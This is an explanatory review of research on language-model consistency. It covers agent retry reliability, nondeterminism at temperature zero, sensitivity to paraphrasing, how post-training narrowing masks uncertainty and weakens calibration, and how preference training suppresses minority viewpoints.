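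Model A is the better choice when retrying is practical, which requires a way to check each attempt and failed attempts that do no lasting harm. Code with tests usually meets both conditions. A refund agent meets neither, because the money has already been sent before any retry, and a program that could check whether a refund was correct could mostly replace the agent. τ-bench can grade agents automatically only because it includes the correct result for each task, worked out beforehand.

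Whether an agent that manages files can safely retry a task depends on how it fails. Rabanser and colleagues compare two hypothetical file agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct, and the other sometimes deletes documents for good, so only the first can safely try again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends that developers test whether an agent that acts on outside systems can recover from its errors.

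Even if the checker wrongly accepts one failed result in ten, model A still gets a correct result on 97.5% of tasks. The checker can also be a person. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because programmers review the suggestions. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

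### How consistent current models are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (The other 24 airline tasks contain errors, such as wrong answer keys.) Their score for outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

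$$(2p_t-1)^2 ,$$

which is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model A would score 0.36 and model B would score 1. An agent that fails at everything would also score 1, so the figure means little without the accuracy next to it. It also flatters inconsistent agents a bit, because five runs can split no more evenly than 3 to 2, and chance often makes the split more lopsided. An agent with an exactly even chance on every task would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

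Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA over the 24 months of model releases in the study. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of actions from run to run but performed them in different orders.

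Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. If they are right, some of the inconsistency comes from the same variety that makes retries useful, and a developer who trains a model to be more consistent should expect retries to help less.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones, on much simpler work, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in a row (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

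The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the questions correctly and passing 92.4% of the families. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of the families.

Even the 85.8% is better than we would expect from the single-try scores. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would pass only 61% of the families. The leaders' errors must therefore cluster in a few families, which makes these models more like B than A. They are less extreme than B, though, because none of the five failed any family completely.

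These results probably understate how well the models handle simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. According to Faisal, people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so they found the questions easy but not trivial. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text might do considerably better.

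Small error rates still matter for agents because one task can take many steps, as Rojas (2026) points out about the single-try scores in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the agent can't correct its errors, its chance of completing 23 steps is below 50%.

### Why temperature zero still gives different outputs

Agents can behave differently from run to run even at temperature zero, where the sampling program always picks the most likely token and chance should play no part. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever a model allowed it, and the agents still varied.

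*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured the effect on plain text. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

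The variation starts with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A language model's calculations consist largely of long sums, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once.

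That number changes with the traffic from other users, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet hours. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can decide which one scores highest. The rest of the response then continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that the differences between responses can't mainly come from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. It then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a test with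 a smaller model.

The choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" makes no difference to a reader. Small differences in wording matter more for an agent, because a slightly different search query can return different pages, and every later step builds on them. A narrower model should have this problem less often, since it has fewer near ties between tokens. Rounding can't explain all of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, because the reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their default settings.

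### The same request in different words

A model that always gives the same output for the same prompt can still treat customers inconsistently, because customers word the same request differently. A narrow model can have one fixed answer to "cancel my subscription" and a different fixed answer to "end my plan".

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to separate the two kinds of variation in *Mapping from Meaning*. They write several paraphrases of a question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", and sample answers to each. The total variance of the answers is the average variance within each phrasing plus the variance between the phrasings' average answers. They call the between-phrasing share of the total the prompt sensitivity ratio.

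Imagine two models that answer two phrasings of a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The narrow model always says yes to the first phrasing and no to the second. The wide model says yes half the time to both. Each has a total variance of 0.25, but the ratio is 1 for the narrow model and 0 for the wide one. A tester who repeated only one phrasing would conclude that the narrow model was perfectly consistent. (For answers in ordinary prose, Cox and colleagues replace the ones and zeros with embeddings, so that similar answers count as similar.)

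Rabanser and colleagues tested agents and found that sensitivity to wording differed a lot between models. They measured it by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then dividing accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording. Many models did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, although most of them performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random. The newest models were generally a little better.

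This ratio can miss a good deal of inconsistency. Suppose an agent solves the first eight of ten tasks in their original wording and the last eight when they are paraphrased. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so it gets a perfect score, even though the outcome changed on four of the ten tasks. The benchmarks that require repeated success have a different limitation, because a low score on them could come from random variation, sensitivity to wording, or both. τ-bench's simulated customer words the request differently on each run, and the variations in *Humanity's First Exam* change objects and layouts as well as wording.

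Sensitivity to wording weakens the case for narrow models in jobs like refunds, because that case relies on finding the failures in testing. If an agent handles group bookings correctly when a request is phrased one way and wrongly when it is phrased another, a single successful test doesn't show that the agent can handle them reliably. The tester has to try many phrasings, and customers will still use some that weren't tested.

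Paraphrasing a question can also help expose errors. On two sets of factual questions, Cox and colleagues compared six answers to one phrasing with one answer to each of six phrasings. Disagreement across phrasings was a better sign of a wrong answer than disagreement within one phrasing, and the extra phrasings didn't reduce accuracy.

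## Factual questions: how narrowing hides a model's uncertainty

Disagreement between answers can also expose errors when a user repeats a question word for word. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Suez Canal opened. The canal opened in 1869, and digging began in 1859.

| Answer | Base model | Narrowed model, if right | Narrowed model, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
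| 1859 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 1871 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A simple way to measure confidence is to group the answers by meaning, so that "1869" and "It opened in 1869" count together, and take the share of the largest group. That gives 60% for the base model and 100% for the narrowed model, whether or not its answer is right. A program that flags every answer below 80% would flag the base model's answer but not the narrowed model's, even when the narrowed model is wrong.

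Narrowing still helps a user who asks only once. Suppose that, over many questions where the base model's answers split 6/3/1, the most common answer is right 60% of the time, the next 30% and the last 10%. A single draw from the base model is right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while a model that always gives the most common answer is right 60% of the time. But because the narrowed model always gives the same answer, users can no longer detect its uncertainty by asking again.

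Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a related score, semantic entropy, in 2023. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to detect errors. They drew ten answers, grouped those that imply each other, and calculated the entropy of the groups' shares. The 6/3/1 split has an entropy of 0.90 and the 10/0/0 split has zero. They targeted arbitrary errors, which may change on a new draw. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

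To test such a score, researchers usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it got right, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every rewording as a different answer. All of these models were post-trained, so post-training doesn't always destroy the signal. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method can't catch errors that a model makes consistently.

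AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model with 99% confidence in all its wrong answers and 100% in all its right ones would have a perfect AUROC, but its confidence could badly overstate its accuracy. Calibration also requires the model's confidence to match how often its answers are right.

### Why base models are calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define calibration for meanings rather than words. Let $c$ be the total probability of all the responses that express the model's most likely answer to a question. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value $q$,

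$$\Pr(\text{most likely answer is right} \mid c = q) = q .$$

Among the questions with 70% confidence, for instance, 70% of the most likely answers should be right.

Nobody trains base models for this, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from learning to predict text. That training minimizes the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the real text. Suppose that a model's top answers are right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. An adjustment could scale down every wording of the top answer on those questions until the total is 60%, and scale up everything else to fill the gap. The average loss would change by

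$$-0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}-0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx-0.023 .$$

This adjustment lowers the loss, so a model that has learned all it easily can from its training text shouldn't be overconfident in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also assume, with only partial proofs, that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. This one has to begin with the first word of the response, so it is easy to learn only if the network can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything.

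The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't cover models after reinforcement learning or preference training, which optimize something other than the probability of real text. Reasoning step by step should also break calibration, even in a base model, because the final answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1.

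Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. Small models made more mistakes, but their answers also disagreed with each other more. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained only by imitation were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training. This fits the theory, since imitation uses the same objective as ordinary text prediction. But by the same reasoning, a model that imitates another model's answers becomes calibrated to how often that model gives each answer, including the wrong ones.

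Step-by-step reasoning broke base models' calibration in mathematics by making them underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up a fairly small share of the responses. This underconfidence does not harm anyone who uses majority voting.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because it covers common misconceptions. If many people repeat a false belief in writing, a model can match the text perfectly and still be confident in that belief.

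### When all ten answers agree

TruthfulQA is also where Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often the warning disappears. Liu drew ten answers to each of its 790 questions, and for 40% of the questions all ten fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. (This follows from the definition, so it isn't an additional finding.)

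A weak signal remained within the individual responses. A model can spread probability over several next words even when all of them lead to the same answer. Liu averaged the entropy of the next-word probabilities over a response, and this score had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. Computing it takes only one response, but the provider has to reveal the word probabilities.

To test whether post-training was responsible, Liu compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 of the questions. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

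These rates depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method compares pairs of neighboring characters, so it can mistake a rewording for a new answer. The base model averaged 9.3 groups per ten answers, and much of that is probably wording. If it really gave nine different answers to almost every question, its disagreement would be as useless a warning as constant agreement. Grouping by embedding similarity raised the 40% to 79%. Programs that check whether answers imply each other found a single group for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the character method. Liu also tried two embedding models on 50 questions. Both showed widespread collapse, but the numbers of groups they found per question were almost uncorrelated. Liu treats this as independent confirmation, but it more likely means that the two models differ on which questions have collapsed.

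Answer length also matters. When Liu raised the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200, the rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%.

Even where the answers did form several groups, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572. Nakkiran and colleagues' exception, not narrowing, can explain that failure. On questions like these, disagreement among a model's answers is a poor indicator of whether they are true, even when the model is wide.

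The differences between post-trained models were also very large.

| Post-trained model | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.5% |

Zephyr and Tulu 3 both had imitation and preference training, but on different data. Liu tested only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to run on a desktop computer, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to other systems. The low figures in the table aren't entirely reassuring, because the overconfident preference-trained model in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison was also a Zephyr model. This suggests that a model can become poorly calibrated long before all its answers agree.

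### Agreement in commercial models

Larger systems' answers to the same question also match each other far more often than they are right. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and had a language model group the answers. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage.

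The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Questions are grouped into ranges by confidence, and the error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across the ranges, weighted by the number of questions in each. The table shows this error, in percentage points, for about 4,300 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Error of agreement | Error of stated confidence |
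|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 18 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 17 | 38 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 23% | 35 | 61 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 51 | 60 |

On average, 83.5% of Claude's answers fell into its largest group, but that group's answer was right only 48.2% of the time. SimpleQA is also one of the sets on which Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Wang and colleagues had no base versions of the commercial models to test.

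Agreement was a better guide than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The comparison is somewhat biased against stated confidence, because Wang and colleagues counted a response as 100% confident whenever they couldn't extract a percentage from it.

Agreement among a larger model's responses can be less informative than agreement among a smaller model's. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 responses that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. One of the two test sets, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last row below is calculated from the others.

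| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Most common answer wrong, all cases | 48% | 52% |
| Wrong when at least 80% agree | 36% | 48% |
| Wrong when fewer agree | about 68% | about 65% |

When the smaller model strongly agrees with itself, its risk of error falls from 48% to 36%. For GPT-4.1, the risk falls only from 52% to 48%. Ding repeated the test with three Claude models on 48 questions and found the same pattern. Opus 4.7 agreed with itself most, but Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often. When each strongly agreed with itself, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

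Some of this agreement comes from the order of the answer options rather than their scientific content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both GPT models chose option D less often than they should have, whatever it contained. Some questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make confident answers look worse than they are.

Asking another company's model is a less independent check than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 shared questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as Ding would expect by chance. The overlap between GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 was too small to rule out chance.

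### Other ways to get a warning

If agreement between repeated answers is a poor guide to a model's uncertainty, users can instead ask the model how sure it is. This doesn't require repeated sampling, and a narrowed model could in principle give the same answer every time and add that it is only 60% sure.

The confidence that models state is often too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. When the test buried the relevant evidence, the models stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of their 167 wrong answers, and less than 50% in only 15. In an easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, but got 83% of them right.

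*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and found large differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always stating 50%. Newer models weren't always better, but larger models did better within each generation, partly because they know more and the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

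Stated confidence and agreement also contain somewhat different information. When *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combined them, the AUROC for the open model gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics tasks was 0.90, higher than with either signal alone.

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can check them for signs that an answer may be wrong. Liu cites two methods that do this, HALT and HalluShift, with reported AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, far above anything Liu got from sampling. Most users of commercial models don't have this access. Such detectors may also work poorly on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple one on models' internal states, and it did worse than semantic entropy even on familiar kinds of questions and got worse on unfamiliar ones.

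A more ambitious solution is to change the training so that agreement becomes a good sign again. The usual reward gives every wrong answer zero, so a model loses nothing by repeating the same mistake. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, add a second term. If $Q$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is the share of the other responses to the same question that agree with it, the reward is

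$$Q+\lambda\,[\,Qa+(1-Q)(1-a)\,],$$

where λ sets the weight of the new term. Suppose that four of eight responses are correct and the other four all make the same mistake, with λ = 1. Each correct response agrees with three of the other seven and earns 1 + 3/7, or 1.43. Each wrong response earns 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. If the four wrong responses were all different, each would earn 1. Correct answers still pay best, but a wrong answer now pays less when others repeat it.

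Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. They calculated confidence as 1 divided by the effective number of answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from the same dataset.

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 29 | 0.71 |
| Reward for correctness only | 31% | 26 | 0.81 |
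| Reward for correctness and agreement | 27% | 10 | 0.91 |

The correctness reward didn't make calibration much worse here, perhaps because these models had already gone through post-training and were overconfident from the start. Adding the new term reduced the calibration error considerably but lowered accuracy somewhat. On average over this and three other question sets that weren't used in training, accuracy was at most 2 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone. The new term can't replace the correctness reward. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only agreement, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model can score well by giving a different wrong answer every time.

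This method narrows the distribution on questions the model can answer correctly and leaves it wide on the others, which is what a user would want. But the evidence comes only from small models and short answers, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a page of advice.

Other researchers reward stated confidence instead. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before reasoning, as an estimate of whether it can solve the problem, and afterwards, as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. The paper reports better calibration without much loss of performance. But this kind of training can also produce confidence estimates that are calibrated yet useless. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, one earlier method lowered the average calibration error of all three models but also lowered their AUROC. They explain that the method drifted toward stating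 nearly the same confidence for every question. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check.

### What a chat user loses

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once sees only one answer, so a wider output distribution wouldn't reveal the model's uncertainty to them. They would have a three in ten chance of getting the 1859 answer. Narrowing helps these users whenever the most common answer is usually right, and a stated confidence or a link to a source is no less useful than before.

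Narrowing harms people who check an answer by asking again. With the 6/3/1 split, two draws disagree 54% of the time, and three draws contain at least two different answers 76% of the time. With the fully narrowed model, a user sees the same date no matter how many times they regenerate the answer. This may be worse than no check, because people tend to take repetition as confirmation. Companies that build products on these models have the same problem if their software samples several answers to decide which ones a person should review.

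Disagreement between a model's answers is still a useful warning when it appears. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1's responses were split, its most common answer was wrong about 65% of the time. A user who gets two different dates from a narrow model therefore has good reason to look the date up, but getting the same date twice is very little evidence that the date is right.

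## Contested questions and advice: which viewpoints remain

The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so a model that gives that year every time leaves nothing out. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a city should ban cars from its center. If a model gives everyone who asks the same argument for the ban, the argument against it is missing from a very large number of conversations.

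### How 60% of raters become 98% of answers

Preference training can have this effect even when the raters are fairly evenly split. Suppose they compare an answer that supports the ban (A) with one that opposes it (B), and 60% prefer A. Developers commonly turn such comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} .$$

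The rewards that fit a 60/40 split differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Under the KL-penalty formula from the section on mathematics, this gap multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.405/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. A model that started with equal shares of A and B therefore ends up choosing A 98.3% of the time. A user would have to ask 41 times to have a better than even chance of seeing B at least once.

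The table gives A's final share for other splits and other values of β, again starting from equal shares.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Smaller values are a problem because the reward gap reflects how many raters preferred A, but training uses it as a measure of how much better A is.

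The same arithmetic helps when a question has a right answer. If 60% of raters pick the correct sum and 40% pick a wrong one, the trained model gives the correct sum 98% of the time. But the ratings don't show whether the raters in the minority added wrongly or oppose car bans, so training removes both kinds of answer equally well.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two early training projects, so a 60/40 split is plausible.

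They mostly blame the starting model, though, rather than a small β. Even at β = 1, the final odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting odds. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, A ends up with 14%, although most raters prefer it. A response with zero probability at the start still has zero probability at the end. In tests with two small models, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses and found that the starting model often considered one vastly more likely than the other, perhaps because longer texts have much lower probabilities. These tests compared individual texts, but many different texts can express the same view. Their combined probability matters to users, and it may be far less lopsided.

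Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the ideal model matches the raters' 60/40 split whatever the starting shares were. The first version damaged the models' language (one response repeated the word "thank" over and over) because the bonus also rewards spreading probability over nonsense. They then applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch with the fitted preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other.

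### Raters who want different things

Matching the learned preferences doesn't help a minority if its preferences were learned poorly. When raters fall into groups with different tastes, a single reward model learns an average that gives more weight to the larger group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that the trained model must then fall short of what a group wants by at least a certain amount. That minimum is higher for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences.

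In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, and a single reward model was trained on their combined choices. When the groups were the same size, the reward model matched the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, so the model scored the response that the smaller group disliked higher more than half the time. The match with the larger group's choices rose only from 67% to 72%.

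Chakraborty and colleagues propose grouping raters by their choices, fitting a separate reward model to each group, and training at every step for whichever group the model currently serves worst. The resulting model beat the original in 60% of comparisons by the smaller group's standards, against 45% after ordinary training on the ten-to-one mixture, with no loss for the larger group.

The method probably can't satisfy both groups so easily on contested questions. In another of their experiments, one group wanted positive movie reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a single review could satisfy both. But an answer can't both recommend a car ban and oppose it. The best the method could do is split its answers between the two sides or present both, and it would do so even if one group made up only 2% of the raters.

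In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured how disagreement among raters affects a model's answers. They used CDEval, a set of nearly 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two answers at opposite ends of a cultural dimension (comfort with uncertainty, in the trip example). They trained copies of Llama-3.1 toward one end and simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions.

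With a very small β of 0.001, the models chose the favored side on 92% of new questions when the training labels were unanimous and on 93% when a quarter of them were reversed, so a 25% minority made no difference. With 45% reversed, they chose it on 70%, though the formula predicts that this minority view should also disappear from the output. The reward models had learned almost nothing from such contradictory labels, and the reward gaps were close to zero. The calculated 98% is therefore better read as what training tends toward when the rewards fit the raters well, and real models can fall well short of it.

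### Three ways to respect disagreement

A model can keep both sides of the car debate in more than one way. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, usually within one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
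- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. If 60% of residents support the ban, so do 60% of its responses.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.

The first two can come apart completely, as three imaginary models show.

| What the model does | Positions one user sees | Effective number of different responses |
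|---|---|---|
| Always lays out both cases | Two | 1 |
| Supports the ban in 60% of responses, opposes it in 40% | One | 1.96 |
| Always supports the ban | One | 1 |

A model that always presents the arguments for and against the ban is exactly as narrow as one that always supports it, but its users learn about the disagreement. Its answers still don't match the population's, because few residents would answer a poll with a summary of both sides. A fall in semantic diversity is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The 78% drop that Karouzos and colleagues measured on value questions could come from either kind of model.

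Someone who wants advice gains little from a model whose opinions match the population's, because each answer gives them one opinion drawn at random. Matching matters more to researchers who use models to try out survey questions. Sorensen and colleagues consider matching the population a poor fit for customer support, and they expect that some models can't satisfy all three definitions at once.

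### Poll answers and long answers

Early evidence that models lose viewpoints came mostly from opinion polls, which test whether a model's answers match a population's. Sorensen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Santurkar and colleagues gave US poll questions to GPT-3 and Jurassic models. The post-trained versions resembled the American public less than the base versions did. According to Xiao and colleagues, the models in that study often put over 99% of the probability on the dominant opinion.

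Sorensen and colleagues then ran a similar comparison on newer models, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After post-training, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26, so even before post-training, both models matched Americans' answers less closely than Japanese respondents did.

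All these models are now several generations old. The poll format is also a problem because it makes the model pick one option, even if it would normally explain both sides.

Training can undo much of the mismatch. Jo (2026, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*) trained a Llama model with only a billion parameters to match the shares of Americans who chose each answer to survey questions. On one question, 54% called education spending a top priority and 4% said the government shouldn't increase it at all. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.17, since temperature can't change which answer ranks first. Jo also reports that a model trained in a similar way on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities.

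The evidence is more favorable for long answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked the base and post-trained chat versions of a small Llama 2 model 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify the responses. Most of the base model's responses took one side, so opposing views appeared in separate responses. Most of the chat model's responses presented both sides. They were also about eleven times as long and varied less from one sample to the next.

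Lake and colleagues also looked for content in the base model's responses to open-ended questions that the chat model left out. The missing content tended to be unhelpful, and they conclude that post-training suppressed little of value. This is good evidence about common views but weaker for rare ones, because a view that appears in 5% of the base model's responses has a 77% chance of not appearing in five samples. GPT-4 judged which content was helpful, and since it had also gone through post-training, it might share the chat model's blind spots.

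Developers can also train a model directly to present several perspectives in a single answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with one small model. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their contributions.

An answer can present two sides and still draw on a small set of facts and arguments. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways. They broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic. For comparison, they did the same with the top 40 pages from a Google search.

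Every system produced less varied claims than the web pages, even those with access to search results. But variety rose substantially in most model families between late 2022 and 2025, contrary to the common assumption that models are only getting narrower. Search results increased variety, especially on topics about the United States, where the sources themselves were more varied. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' own knowledge resembled English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition.

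Forty web pages are a demanding comparison because few people read that many. Someone who would have stopped after two might get more variety from a model. The score also counts false claims, so some of the extra variety in smaller models may be mistakes.

### Asking for the other side

A one-sided default matters less if users can get another view by asking. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat but switches to a vegan one once told the user is vegan. Their main experiment tested whether training a model toward one side damages its ability to switch.

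Before training, Llama-3.1 could follow instructions to answer from either end of a cultural dimension on 88% of new questions. After imitation training toward one end, it could do so on 0.9%, and it gave the trained answer whichever view the instructions described. Its accuracy at identifying which of two answers expressed a given view also fell, from 76% to 11%. After further training on only that identification task, it could again answer from either end when instructed, on 95% of questions, while its default answer stayed on the trained side for 90%.

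These figures come from multiple-choice questions and exaggerate what a chat user would experience. When the same models wrote free-form answers, a judge rated how well they argued for the side they hadn't been trained on. The score fell from 6.3 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. The models could still argue for that side, but less strongly. Dierking and colleagues also stress that commercial post-training mixes many goals and values, whereas theirs had only one.

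They repeated the experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. The untrained model took the liberal position on 82% of them. Training toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, a much smaller loss than before. Identification improved from 13% to 33%, so a failure to recognize the other view can't fully explain the loss here.

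Mild preference training made GPT-4.1 mini's default answers almost completely one-sided, but the model still followed instructions to favor either side on more than 80% of questions. After stronger training, that figure fell below 25%. A developer can therefore have a predictable default and keep other views available on request, but has to test for both, because the default looks the same whether or not the other views are still available.

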